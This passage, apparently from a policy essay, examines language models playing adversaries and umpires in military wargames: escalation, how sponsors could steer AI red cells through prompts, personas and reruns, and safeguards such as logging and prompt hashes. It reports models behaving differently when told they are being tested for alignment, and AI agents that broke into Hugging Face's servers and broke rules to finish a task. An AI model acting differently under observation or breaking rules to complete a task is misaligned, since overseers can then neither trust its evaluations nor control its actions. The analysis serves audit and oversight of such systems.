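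The number of turns may also matter. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts and found that models accepted more civilian casualties in later turns than in early ones. The Arctic game stopped after five turns. Its players might have escalated more in a longer game, though its prompt also included a penalty for escalation.

Some escalation is simply noise. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the user can turn the randomness down. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 experiment with Mistral 7B, a small model, and scored each country's escalation:

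| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.37 |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 |
| Prompt asks the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 |

The last change took fewer than 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800, and it eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter ran each version only ten times, with one model, but the effect was large. They picked Mistral 7B because they expected it to escalate easily. In Snow Globe, however, players using Mistral 7B had tended to drift towards negotiation. So the same small model was too mild in one game and occasionally used nuclear weapons in another, which is hard to explain by anything fixed in the model.

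If the umpire is also a language model, it may contribute to escalation too. Matlin lists escalation through adjudication among the ways such games can fail.

### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose starting with one scenario and one fixed version of one model, and varying whether the designers or the players set the goals and whether players choose moves from a menu or describe them in their own words. They think a few hundred games would be enough.

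It would be worth adding deadlines, because the evidence for them is so strong. Three choices with two settings each make eight versions:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions

8 × 50 games = 400 games

Every game would then help to answer all three questions. Half of the 400 would have a deadline and half would not, and the same goes for goals and menus, so each comparison would be between 200 games and 200 others. That is enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points. The causes predict different patterns:

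| Main cause | Where nuclear use should be common |
|---|---|
| Training text | In all eight versions, and more in some languages than in others |
| Objectives | In the four versions with a set goal |
| Menu | In the four versions with a menu |
| Deadline | In the four versions with a known last turn |

The pattern will probably be messier than the one in the table. For example, a deadline may matter only to a player with a goal it could fail to reach in time. The researchers could see this by comparing the eight versions, but not by changing one thing at a time.

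The training text is the hardest cause to test, because researchers can't remove texts from a model's training after it is finished. They could instead run the same games in several languages, or give one copy of the model extra training on crises that ended in compromise and compare it with the original.

Two more changes would be easy to make. In some games, the scoring should allow a state that used nuclear weapons to lose even if it held more territory. The game could also end at a random turn, so that nobody can plan for the last one.

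League and Dawson want to follow their first study with two others. The second would examine when models stop reasoning and start reciting history, by beginning with a real crisis and changing more of its details each time. The third would repeat the experiments with other companies' models to see whether the findings apply to language models in general. They would like to run these models on their own computers, since a company might update its model partway through the study. But the newest models, which may be the ones governments use, usually run only on their developers' machines.

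If the first study found that the objectives caused the escalation, the earlier experiments would have measured their own rules more than the models.

### What each cause would mean for a red cell

If the training text causes the escalation, an AI adversary will tend to be too ready to use nuclear weapons whichever country it plays, because it treats public threats as real intentions. A sponsor could allow for a consistent error in one direction. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint and living with defeat, partly because models will be trained on it. That might make models safer as advisers. But if an AI Russia became calmer because American professors had written more about compromise, it would have been sanitized, since Russian leaders' views would not have changed. Using the 50 words that calmed Mistral 7B would sanitize an AI adversary in the same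 way.

If AI players escalate because of the objectives they are given, we can learn as little about the real enemy from a nuclear strike in the game as from the wars between Snow Globe's hawks. People who study Beijing have to judge whether it would insist on settling a dispute on its own terms, but the game can still show what might follow if it did. Whoever sets the objective can also choose it to produce a particular result.

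A menu of moves can be realistic, since real leaders often choose from options their staff have prepared. In these games, however, the designer prepares the options. If menus turn out to cause escalation, designers should either let the model write its own moves or find out which options officials of the simulated government would really put forward, and when.

Deadlines are the cause of escalation most likely to be realistic. In Millennium Challenge, Van Riper's rogue general faced an ultimatum that was about to expire, expected an attack in any case, and struck first. GPT-5.2's reasoning on turn 15 was similar. But a state still has to face retaliation, its allies and its own people after a real deadline passes, whereas a player faces nothing after the last turn of a game. Human players know this too, and Rubel noticed that it leads them to take more risks than real commanders. An AI enemy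 that fires only on the final turn is probably reacting to the end of the game.

These results cannot show how often a real government would use nuclear weapons, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. Human wargames are the nearest comparison, and some, such as Proud Prophet, also ended in nuclear war. The eight versions of the game would be more useful if teams of people also played a few of them. If people under the same deadline and scoring rule used nuclear weapons as often as the models, the game would be the main cause of the escalation.

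Panda and Reddie go further, arguing that games between models aren't really wargames because they provide evidence about models and not about the people who would fight. League and Dawson reply that this evidence is worth having because leaders will increasingly make decisions with an AI's advice. On either view, a sponsor whose AI red cell has just launched a nuclear strike should run the game again before telling anyone what the enemy might do. The second run should give Red a different goal and have no announced last turn, to see whether the strike still happens.

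## Could a sponsor still control what an AI adversary does?

A sponsor could control an AI adversary more easily than Joint Forces Command controlled Van Riper, and fewer people would notice. In 2002 the controllers often had to intervene during play because they could not know beforehand what Red would do. Each time, someone had to give an order to a person who might object and keep a copy. A sponsor with an AI red cell can play the whole game in private, adjust the AI's instructions until Red does what the sponsor wants, and then run the official game without intervening.

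An AI adversary can leave a better record than a human one because every prompt and answer is already text that a program can save. Whether outsiders could detect interference by the sponsor depends on who keeps that record and whether it covers any games the sponsor runs privately as well as the official one.

### The interventions of 2002, repeated with AI

| What control did in 2002 | How a sponsor could do it with AI | What AI changes |
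|---|---|---|
| Barred Red from laying mines before the start | Leave mines off Red's menu | Hides it during play, because Red never asks for mines. Anyone who reads the saved menu could spot the gap |
| Stopped Red from starting attacks at night, when Blue was short of staff | Not needed, because AI could cover Blue's night shift | Removes the reason for it |
| Restored the fleet and shortened the list of losses | Overrule the AI umpire | Makes it easier to detect, if the log keeps both rulings |
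| | Tell the AI umpire beforehand that Blue's ships are hard to sink | Hides it, because there is no ruling to overrule |
| Sent orders to Red's staff without telling the red commander | Edit Red's prompt in mid-game | Keeps it, and nobody resigns. Comparing one turn's prompt with the next would reveal it |
| Refused a chemical attack as out of character | Write a dislike of chemical weapons into the persona | Hides it, because Red never proposes the attack |
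| Scripted the surrender of two islands | Add the surrender to the record that Red reads each turn | Keeps it. The log would contain an event that no player's move had caused |

AI clearly removes only the night rule, but it also weakens the excuse for refloating the fleet. In 2002 control could not both accept the loss and continue the game. With AI players, control can copy the game when the carrier sinks, then continue one copy with the loss and the other without it.

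The persona line is probably the most troubling entry in the table. In 2002 control had to refuse Red's request for sarin openly, and its changing reasons showed that the refusal did not rest only on the general's character. If an AI's persona rules out chemical weapons, the AI never asks for them, and control never has to refuse or explain why.

### A single sentence can do it

A sponsor could steer an AI adversary with a line in the prompt that mentions neither weapons nor the enemy. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models play a leader deciding whether to start a war. Each model rated its willingness from 0 to 100 in 32 situations that varied in the chance of success, public support and expected losses. Chupilkin then repeated the questions with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the top.

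The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The sentence also changed the models' priorities. Without it, the chance of success influenced 17 of the 20 models most, but when it was included, civilian deaths were the strongest influence on 12 of them.

These were single questions with numerical answers, which is very different from commanding Red in a campaign. But someone checking a prompt for bias would look at the persona and the objective, and might overlook a notice about testing, which a contractor could even add by accident.

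### Choosing the enemy by choosing the model

Sponsors have always chosen their red players. With an AI adversary, they could also try ten red commanders in the same game and keep the one that produced the outcome they preferred, which they could not do with human players.

The range to choose from is wide. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, every model faced the same last move of a game in which only its own side had nuclear weapons. When the two sides were level, these were the results in English, with 30 attempts for each model:

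| Model | Attempts ending in a nuclear launch |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% |

Three of these models come from one company, so a sponsor could switch from an enemy that never launches to one that nearly always does without changing suppliers. The official record would show only that the sponsor had bought a particular product, perhaps because it was cheaper.

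The enemy can also change without anyone intending it. If a sponsor plays half the games in March and half in June, and the supplier updates the model in between without announcing it, the sponsor may have faced a different enemy in each half.

### The supplier's rules as an excuse

AI companies limit what their models will help with, and a sponsor can benefit from those limits without asking for them. For example, a model might decline to plan a sarin attack without anyone at headquarters vetoing it.

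How the program handles a refusal can affect both the game's outcome and its record. In a trial run for *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a study of AI umpires, one model's usage rules blocked a ruling on a move that touched on biological risk. The model refused a second time and gave a ruling on the third attempt. If the programmer had allowed only two attempts, the move would have had no result. If the program had recorded a missing answer as "no action", the log would have made the enemy look peaceful.

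Wording affects refusals too. When the nuclear study asked models directly whether to launch, several refused to answer, but all nine answered when it presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A sponsor can therefore often decide whether Red has a nuclear option by choosing how to word the question, and can blame the supplier if the model refuses a direct question.

Refusals may be rare. Epstein's main experiment made 3,421 requests and got no refusals, though its subject was not a war. A company has good reasons not to let its model plan nerve gas attacks for every customer who says the plan is for a game. A person on the red side could work around a refusal by writing "Red uses sarin at the landing sites" without technical detail and leaving the umpire to estimate the effect. If that is not possible, the game's report should list the refusal as a gap in the game, not as the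 enemy's choice.

### Running the game until Blue wins

One of the main attractions of AI wargames is that they are cheap to repeat. This also gives sponsors a form of control that Joint Forces Command never had.

Suppose Blue wins 20% of the time. If the sponsor runs ten games:

chance that Blue loses all ten: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

chance that Blue wins at least one: 1 − 0.107 = 0.893

So the sponsor has an 89% chance of getting at least one Blue victory, and can publish that game with its complete log. The log would be genuine, and nobody would have barred a move or changed a ruling.

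A saved game makes this cheaper still. Suppose that to win, Blue has to get through four turns, with a two-in-three chance each time:

(2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20

If Blue has a two-thirds chance of winning each of four turns, it wins all four about 20% of the time. But a sponsor who replays each lost turn until Blue wins it will need, on average, one and a half attempts per turn, or six turns of play instead of four. Blue then wins every time, for about 50% more computing, and the turns that are kept read like one continuous game. This has the same effect as refloating Blue's sunken fleet in Millennium Challenge 2002, except that the record no longer shows the loss.

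An AI adversary can end up favoring Blue without any dishonesty. If Blue loses a test game badly, the designer will suspect a bug, find something to fix and try again, but if the game ends as expected, the designer has no reason to look for bugs. After a few rounds, the prompt contains only the corrections that helped Blue.

Turning down the model's randomness would not solve the problem. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) replayed a game between six AI players ten times, at the setting meant to remove chance, and still got between five and six different games on average. An auditor therefore cannot check a published game by rerunning it and expecting the same moves. The auditor can run 20 new games, and if Blue wins about four of them, that would at least show that the published victory was unusual.

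### An umpire that leans

A sponsor who controls the umpire can leave Red free to choose its moves and still control their effects. For example, if the red cell mines the port, the umpire can rule that Blue's escorts swept the mines. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) blames unreliable wargames partly on the belief that umpires are impartial.

Most of the evidence on how wording biases AI umpires comes from outside wargaming, where developers use language models to mark other models' work. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave an AI judge sample verdicts before it marked answers to questions about videos. When most of the samples were acceptances, the judge accepted answers 20 to 30 percentage points more often than people did. Samples weighted equally heavily towards rejection had no such effect. If AI umpires behave similarly, a sponsor could make one generous by choosing sample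 rulings in which Blue's plans succeed, but would find it harder to make one strict.

A false note from a supposed expert can lead an AI judge to rule against facts it has confirmed itself. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges confirmed that a program had moved 200 database rows correctly, but the one that had also read such a note gave the work a failing grade. In a wargame, the note might be an intelligence assessment claiming that Blue's defences would have stopped the attack.

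Telling the umpire to be fair may not help much. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that showing an LLM judge information about earlier scores affected the scores it gave. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect in the case tested.

The sponsor's own course material can also bias the model. Faculty at the U.S. Army War College used a language model to help decide results in seminars, loading it with course material and telling it to rely mainly on that. In the first version they gave it no criteria for comparing the two sides' plans. It chose the balance of risk and decisiveness, the combined use of different kinds of forces, and relations with allies, which the faculty noticed were roughly what the course teaches. This is fine in a classroom, where the faculty also changed some results on purpose, for example so that students would have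 to recover a disabled ship. But a test of a new concept would be circular if the umpire had been given the concept, because it might favour Blue for following it.

### How much difference an umpire makes

Epstein's main experiment is the closest to a real wargame. It used an exercise about the aftermath of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Over nine games, scripted players made 378 moves and stated the odds of success for each. Epstein kept the moves and die rolls the same and changed only the umpire.

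In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, that claim set a target of 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the move succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the target at 12 and added no bonus, so the same move failed.

Epstein also had the same models judge the same moves a second time. They changed 3% to 6% of the results when they started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, and 14% to 16% when they ruled freely. A sponsor who dislikes a free ruling may therefore be able to get a different one just by asking again.

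These changes are hard to see in the totals. Under the rulebook, 271 moves succeeded. A panel of four models from different companies changed 40 results, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures:

271 + 24 − 16 = 279

The success rate rose from 72% to 74%, so a reviewer who checked only that figure would have found nothing odd.

Individual rulings matter because a conclusion can depend on very few of them. One of the exercise's published findings, that a new generation of AI agents would take up the work of the earlier ones, rested on 15 rulings. It came true in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number changed every time one of the judges ruled again. Another finding rested on 190 rulings and hardly changed. In the island game, the warning about the port rests on a single ruling about mines, so a sponsor would need to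 influence only that ruling.

The study measures how much the umpire matters but does not show which umpire is right. Its players could not react to the rulings, and Epstein was testing a game made by Epstein's own organisation.

Adjudication opacity, where nobody can tell why an umpire ruled as it did, is a problem with human umpires too. An AI umpire has the advantage that it can easily write out its reasons for every ruling. But *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 studies, warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. A model's confidence may be no more reliable. In 1,511 rulings, the four models on Epstein's panel never expressed uncertainty, and the rulings they disagreed on most were no more likely to differ from the rulebook's.

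### No career to protect, and no way to resign

A language model has no promotion to lose, unlike Van Riper's chief of staff, who was taking orders from his own boss. Most human red players face a milder version of that pressure, since they may one day need a job or a favour from someone on the Blue side. A model also plays its fiftieth game as hard as its first, and it doesn't become cynical when control forbids its best moves, as Rubel saw human players do.

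The counterargument is that people find out about a sponsor's interference because the red cell complains. Van Riper could object to orders given behind his back, but a model would not notice them. If somebody rewrote its persona between the sixth and seventh turns, it would play the new character and would not complain to a reporter.

A model can lack independence even without a career to protect. Matlin and colleagues warn that the training that makes models agreeable can lead them to confirm an operator's assumptions in a red-team exercise. The Defense Science Board worried about human teams that tried to guess what the sponsor wanted to hear, and a model may do something similar even though it gains nothing. The employee who writes the prompt still has a career to consider, and the company involved hopes to renew its contract.

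A sponsor could ask the model to dissent. After each turn, a separate copy could list the moves that the real enemy would probably consider but that the rules exclude. This would take very little effort, and few human red cells have time to do it. The list might well include the missing mines. However, the sponsor would still decide whether to ask for the list and whether to keep it.

Van Riper was already retired in 2002, so he had no career to protect and could resign. An AI red cell has no career to protect either, but it cannot resign. Having no career to protect is probably the less important of the two, since a human red player who fears for a promotion can still tell a colleague what happened.

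### Safeguards and what they cost

People who do not answer to the sponsor should write Red's prompt, including the persona, the objective and any menu of options, and the sponsor should not be able to edit it. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) proposes similar safeguards for red teams that examine companies' plans, with rules on independence, grades for evidence and fixed reporting lines, though nobody has tested them yet. Evidence grades would also suit a persona, with each line marked as coming from a documented case, an inference or a guess. A line such as "would never use chemical weapons" would then need a source.

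This approach still needs the specialists whose scarcity made AI attractive, but one group could write a prompt for many games, which would take much less of their time than playing in each. They could also get the enemy wrong in their own way, as Team B did, so the group should include people who disagree with one another.

Before the first run, the red team should settle the objective, and the organisers should write down how many games they will play, what counts as a Blue victory and what would justify throwing a game out. This is hard because designers discover real mistakes only by playing. A rule against any change would stop them from correcting errors such as a game in which Russia sells gas to Poland.

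A workable compromise is to allow corrections, but restart the count of games after each one and keep the old games in the report. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a test of cheap models on a strategy game, comes close to this. Its accounts ran out of credit partway through one batch, which also lacked a later fix to the program. The whole batch was discarded and rerun, and the paper explains why. If the discarded results had also been printed, readers could have checked that the new ones were not simply more convenient.

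The organisers should also report every run and every override. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends publishing the exact model version, prompt, settings and date, and how much the results varied between runs. A program can guard against quiet edits by storing a hash of each prompt, which is a short code computed from the text. If anyone alters a word, the code changes. Chupilkin's experiment stored a hash with every answer, and *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), a simulation of international politics in English and Turkish, stored hashes of its briefings at every event.

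Saving all this is cheap, but reading it is not. Fifty games of 20 turns, with one prompt for Red and one for the umpire on each turn, produce

50 × 20 × 2 = 2,000 prompts

A program can flag the turns on which the fixed instructions changed, but a person still has to decide whether the change mattered. Comparing hashes also can't show whether the prompt was slanted from the beginning. In a classified game, few people may be allowed to read the log, just as few were allowed to read Van Riper's much shorter report.

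The biggest gap is unlogged runs. A sponsor could rehearse on another account and switch to the official one only once the wording is right. To prevent this, someone outside the sponsor's office would have to run the model, or at least compare the supplier's bill with the number of games reported.

The best precaution for the umpire is probably to start from written rules, let the AI adjust them, and have it rule a second time on whatever the main conclusion depends on. Epstein suggests publishing a short statement of how the umpire worked, how often it disagreed with itself, and how many rulings lie behind each finding. These precautions cost money and can create false confidence, because a stable umpire can be wrong every time. They also shift power from the umpire to whoever writes the rules. Good records are also hard to keep. Epstein acknowledges in the study's own statement that it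 did not record the models' exact versions or settings, and that no human checked the rulings.

A game meant only for training needs little of this, provided the players know that the staff may adjust results. If a sponsor plans to cite the game as evidence, it should also put one person in charge of the AI red cell. That person would read Red's prompt every turn, record refusals and overrides, and have the right to stop the game and write a separate report. This offsets some of the saving in staff, but it gives the red cell a person who can resign. Ideally the person would be retired, as Van Riper was.

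## Would anyone act on what an AI adversary shows, and should they?

Suppose the navy in the island game has taken every precaution, and its AI red cell mines the port in 41 games out of 50. The head of plans could still dismiss the finding because chatbots are known to make things up. If the port had stayed open in 41 games, the head of plans might have put "82%" on a slide and treated it as a measurement. How readily people believe a machine's finding may depend on whether they welcome it.

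### Excuses and percentages

LeMay had to accuse the organisers of the Sigma games of rigging them in order to dismiss the results. A sponsor who wants to dismiss a game with an AI red cell has an easier excuse, because language models make errors that no specialist would. ChatGPT's offer of gas to Poland in the Arctic game had little to do with the moves that divided the NATO officers, but anyone who disliked the game could have used the offer to discredit the rest of it.

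Some commanders may decline to act on an AI's output even when it has made no error. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* cites a practitioner's summary of several surveys, including research by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to the summary, commanders in the field did not want AI to second-guess them, whatever it was called. A commander might think the AI was right and still feel unable to base a decision on it without something more. This account is second-hand, and commanders may act differently under pressure than they say they would in surveys.

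The opposite danger is that people trust numbers too much. An essay in War on the Rocks warns of "false precision" and argues that most wargames don't need more exact results to be better. When an umpire rules that a carrier has survived a missile attack, everyone can see that a person made a judgement. A figure of 82% looks more objective, but it depends on judgements somebody made while writing the prompt.

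### Cadets and AI advice

The best evidence on how officers treat AI comes from experiments in which it advises them instead of playing the enemy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person saw pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst gave an opinion, which was wrong about half the time, and the person could then change their answer. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

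| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The first two rows are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For only the trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after allowing for differences between the groups.

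Kahn and colleagues read the second row as a sign that both groups turned down a lot of good advice. It probably exaggerates. The cadets had 516 of these trials, so the AI was right in about 258, and the study counts 229 as rejections:

229 ÷ 258 ≈ 0.89

The study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. By that measure, cadets did not follow nearly nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. But cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so most of the 229 had probably given the right answer already.

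The cadets responded to whether an adviser was described as tested, and hardly cared whether it was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, and outside the laboratory it often would be. But in the experiment the label was uninformative, because the adviser described as "extensively" tested was wrong as often as the other one. A sponsor who reads that a company trained its AI adversary on a state's doctrine is in a similar position. Officers who have learned to trust tested systems may trust any system described as tested.

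The cadets were also about 22 years old, and the pictures had right answers that they could check against a guide. A senior official who wonders whether Beijing would attack a port has no such guide, so they might rely more on the AI or more on their existing opinion.

Earlier research suggests that experience can reduce over-reliance on AI or increase it. Horowitz and Kahn had given the same task to 9,000 adults, and found that over-reliance followed something like the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people who know a little are the most overconfident. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly suggests that the risks of military AI may change as people learn more about it. But Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied,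 so a gamemaster who has checked forty sensible moves from an AI playing Russia may not look closely at the next one.

Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* proposes using wargames to learn how AI advice affects people's choices in a nuclear crisis. Researchers could similarly study how officials respond to red cells by giving each official one of four versions of a game report, in which a welcome or unwelcome finding is credited to a human red cell or an AI. If officials believed the AI more than the humans when the finding was welcome, and less when it was unwelcome, sponsors would have to guard against too much trust in the first case and too little in the second.

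### Decision laundering

Matlin's position paper argues that no wargame with language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response until it has an "auditable safety case". Its main concern is open-ended games, in which a model's words can determine both what a country attempts and what happens as a result.

An earlier review by Matlin and colleagues helps explain the concern. It sorts wargames by how much freedom the players and the umpire have. In Stratego, fixed rules bind both, so anyone can judge a program by counting its wins. In the board game Diplomacy, players bargain in their own words, but fixed rules still decide the battles. In matrix games and political crisis games, both players and umpires are free. Language models have only recently made it possible to automate these games, which have no score to show whether the model got it right.

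Two of the paper's five failure modes, adjudication opacity and escalation through adjudication, concern the umpire. A third, role collapse, affects the players. A fourth is a failure of strategic imagination, which presumably covers a model that keeps to familiar moves and never finds the surprising ones a red cell is meant to find.

The remaining one, decision laundering, may be the most serious because it doesn't require the model to make any mistake. An official's preference goes into the game and comes out looking like evidence. Suppose the head of plans has already decided to land the brigade at the main port, and orders a game in which the neighbour is cautious. The port stays open, and the plan goes to the minister with a note that the navy tested it against an AI adversary. The minister is now less likely to ask why the navy chose that port, even though nobody has lied.

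Human games can also give decisions false credibility. Joint Forces Command's spokesman announced that Millennium Challenge had validated its main concepts, although the exercise's controllers had scripted the ending. But that exercise involved thousands of people, some of whom talked to reporters. An AI game needs only a small staff, and its result can seem impartial because a computer has no obvious interest in the plan.

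A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants. "Auditable" means that somebody else can check the evidence. For the island game, the case might begin with a narrow claim, such as "this adversary can find ways to delay a landing, but cannot estimate how likely the neighbour is to use them". It would then list the tests behind that claim, the known errors, the model version and the changes that would make the case invalid. An auditor who saw the minister's note would notice that it relied on an estimate of likelihood, which the case says the adversary cannot provide.

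According to Matlin, neither benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, nor more wargames would be enough. Wargames can expose a failure but cannot show that no others exist. The position paper proposes using open-ended games mainly to stress-test AI systems that may influence real decisions, so the AI itself is the subject of the game.

Human red cells have never had to meet this standard. The Sigma games had no safety case, and Team B would have had trouble writing one. If sponsors must meet the standard for an AI but not for human players, they may go back to human players without getting a better answer. But a minister can ask a colonel why Red did something, and can call in a second colonel who disagrees. It seems reasonable to require a safety case when officials will cite the game as a reason for a decision, and much less when they use it only to get ideas.

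### Testing laws against an AI enemy

CSIS wants games like Red Kraken to be used more widely, and soon. It sees them as "legislative test ranges" for draft bills, and wants government departments to keep testing the new powers as they put them into effect. It also wants Congress to fund such games across the intelligence agencies and the departments responsible for defence, transport and cybersecurity, with AI playing Russia and Iran as well as China.

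The argument about cost is older. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes wargaming as central to strategy but costly and opaque, and proposes using AI to open it to more people. League and Dawson add in War on the Rocks that human players are hard to experiment on. Players' backgrounds bias their play in ways that are difficult to measure, their condition varies from day to day, and games push them towards action. Even a well-funded human game could not be run enough times to account for all of this.

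An AI adversary could help staff who are drafting a bill. Suppose the bill pays ports to improve their computer security but gives nothing to the companies that write their cargo software, and an AI playing China attacks that software. The staff can confirm the gap by reading the bill, without knowing whether Beijing would exploit it. Closing it might be worthwhile even if the attacker were a criminal gang.

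CSIS goes further and wants games that vary the warning time and the risk of escalation "to judge how an adversary is likely to respond". Three moves of a token game don't support that kind of prediction.

Its account of the game also shows how easily a game can lend support to existing proposals. CSIS recommends several measures, including long-term renewal of an existing law on sharing information about cyberattacks, and a bill that would extend cybersecurity grants to states until 2035. It suggests that the grants could include matching incentives for ports and transport authorities, which would address problems that came up in the game. Another of the bills had been introduced in June, a month before the game. A game in which Red attacked whatever Blue left exposed could not show that these measures were better than others, though they may be good ones, and nothing suggests that CSIS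 designed the game to favour them.

### How odd people are

Cohen doubts that a model will ever do the job, even with better evidence. A model that could copy human decisions in a game still wouldn't capture "how weird people are". People play a wargame with survival in mind, whether a soldier's or a state's, and balance their own interests against a general wish for stability. A language model, in Cohen's view, optimizes its output for an assigned goal. Cohen also notes that professional wargamers usually care more about how players reach their decisions than about who wins. If so, a game is largely a way to study human decisions, and replacing a player with an AI leaves fewer of them to study.

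Cohen also has a practical worry. Wargames often depend on discretion, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were willing to break rules to finish a task. A sponsor might reasonably hesitate to give an AI both secret plans and internet access. This is a computer security problem, and running the model on a computer with no outside access would remove most of it.

The argument that AI adversaries behave oddly is harder to answer, and better models may not help. Matlin and colleagues expect AI to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day, but a brilliant planner might still be a poor imitation of a real admiral, who may be tired, resent the army or have misread a report. This matters less when the sponsor only wants to know the worst that the enemy's weapons could do.

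Oddness can also be partly measured. Researchers could have 20 groups of people and 20 copies of a model play the same opening turn. If the people came up with nine different moves and the model only two, the model would have missed much of the variety, even if both chose the same move most often. A model that produced nine would not necessarily be odd in the right way, but it would have matched the number of different moves people made, which a comparison of averages does not measure.

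### Ways to check an AI adversary

The most obvious check is a blind comparison with human specialists, which the Arctic game lacked. An editor should first rewrite every move in the same style, or the judges will recognise AI prose. The judges should then say whether a person made each move and, separately, whether the real government might make it. With 40 moves, half from people, a judge who guessed who made each one would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time, so a score that high would suggest a real difference between the human and AI moves.

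The organisers could also mix in disguised moves that the government made in little-known incidents. If the specialists thought those unrealistic, their approval of the model's moves would be weak evidence that the model's moves were realistic. Without this check, a model could pass by making the same mistakes as the specialists.

Replaying past crises lets researchers compare the AI's moves with what the real government did. But the model's training data may include how those crises ended, as with Napoleon, and changing the names may not help if it recognises the story. Researchers can ask the model to identify each disguised crisis and drop any that it gets right. It may still have memorised cases that it can't name, so crises that began after its training ended are safer. Any documents added to its prompt must stop at the same date.

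Scoring these replays is easy to get wrong, because governments are usually cautious. Suppose that in 30 crises the government held back 24 times and attacked six times. A model that always predicted restraint would be right in 80% of them:

24 ÷ 30 = 0.8

It would also miss every attack. A planner should therefore look at the six separately and check whether the model did better on them than a specialist, or than the rule that a government will do what it did last time.

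Chupilkin found that models may also become less warlike when a prompt mentions a test, and recommends that safety evaluations vary whether they disclose their purpose. The prompts used to test an AI adversary should therefore resemble the game's prompts. Otherwise, researchers may approve an adversary that is calmer or more aggressive in testing than the one the navy faces in the game.

Comparing several models is much cheaper, and because models differ so widely, it will often show that a finding depends on the supplier. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may have learned the same opinion from similar text. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* describes an earlier test, based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. Five models might all expect Russia to cheat on a ceasefire because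 they share that bias. Rubel saw a similar problem with people when the same experts kept turning up at different games.

The last method is to change one assumption at a time, as League and Dawson did when they gave Red a new objective. In the island game, the navy could remove one line at a time from Red's prompt and play 50 games without it. These results are invented:

| Line removed from Red's prompt | Games in which Red mined the port |
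|---|---|
| None | 41 of 50 |
| Your country has claimed the island for forty years | 40 of 50 |
| You want to avoid a wider war | 37 of 50 |
| You think the ally will give up if landing becomes too costly | 12 of 50 |

The finding depends mostly on the last line. The navy can now ask people who study the neighbour whether its leaders really believe that, which is a better question than whether the AI is realistic. This method cannot show which version of the enemy is true. But it needs no secret information, new crises or panel of judges, so a sponsor with time for only one check should probably choose it.

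### How much checking each use needs

In Defense One, Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney sort uses of AI by whether people understand the topic and whether they know the game system. AI is relatively sound on familiar topics, because people can cross-check its results. The risks grow when the topic is poorly understood, and they are worst when the designers are also building a completely new game to explore it. An AI playing a nuclear-armed state in a crisis that has never happened usually falls into this last group.

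The use that a sponsor makes of the answer matters as well:

| Use | Checking needed |
|---|---|
| Listing moves the enemy could make | Little. Staff can check whether each move is possible |
| Giving officers practice | Little, if an instructor corrects the errors |
| Finding gaps in a plan or a bill | Some. Staff must confirm that the gap exists |
| Comparing two Blue plans | A lot. Red's habits may happen to suit one plan, so vary the model and the prompt |
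| Predicting what a government would do | The most. Compare with specialists and recent crises |
| Estimating the chance of nuclear war | No current method is enough |

A bad idea on a list of enemy moves wastes a few minutes. The list becomes dangerous if somebody later reads it as complete. A human specialist should therefore add a short note of what is missing, such as chemical attacks that the developer's rules excluded.

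Sponsors can also shift from one use of a finding to another without noticing. "The AI found that the port could be mined" needs little evidence, but after two briefings it may have become "the enemy will mine the port", which needs more.

A sponsor doesn't always need an accurate prediction to act, however. Suppose that preparing a second landing site would cost $10 million and would fully protect the navy against a closed port, which would otherwise cost $200 million. Preparing it is worthwhile if the chance of mining is above

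10 ÷ 200 = 0.05, or 5%

The precaution would make sense even if the AI's 82% were far too high. The navy only has to think mining is a realistic possibility, and it can judge that from the neighbour's minelayers.

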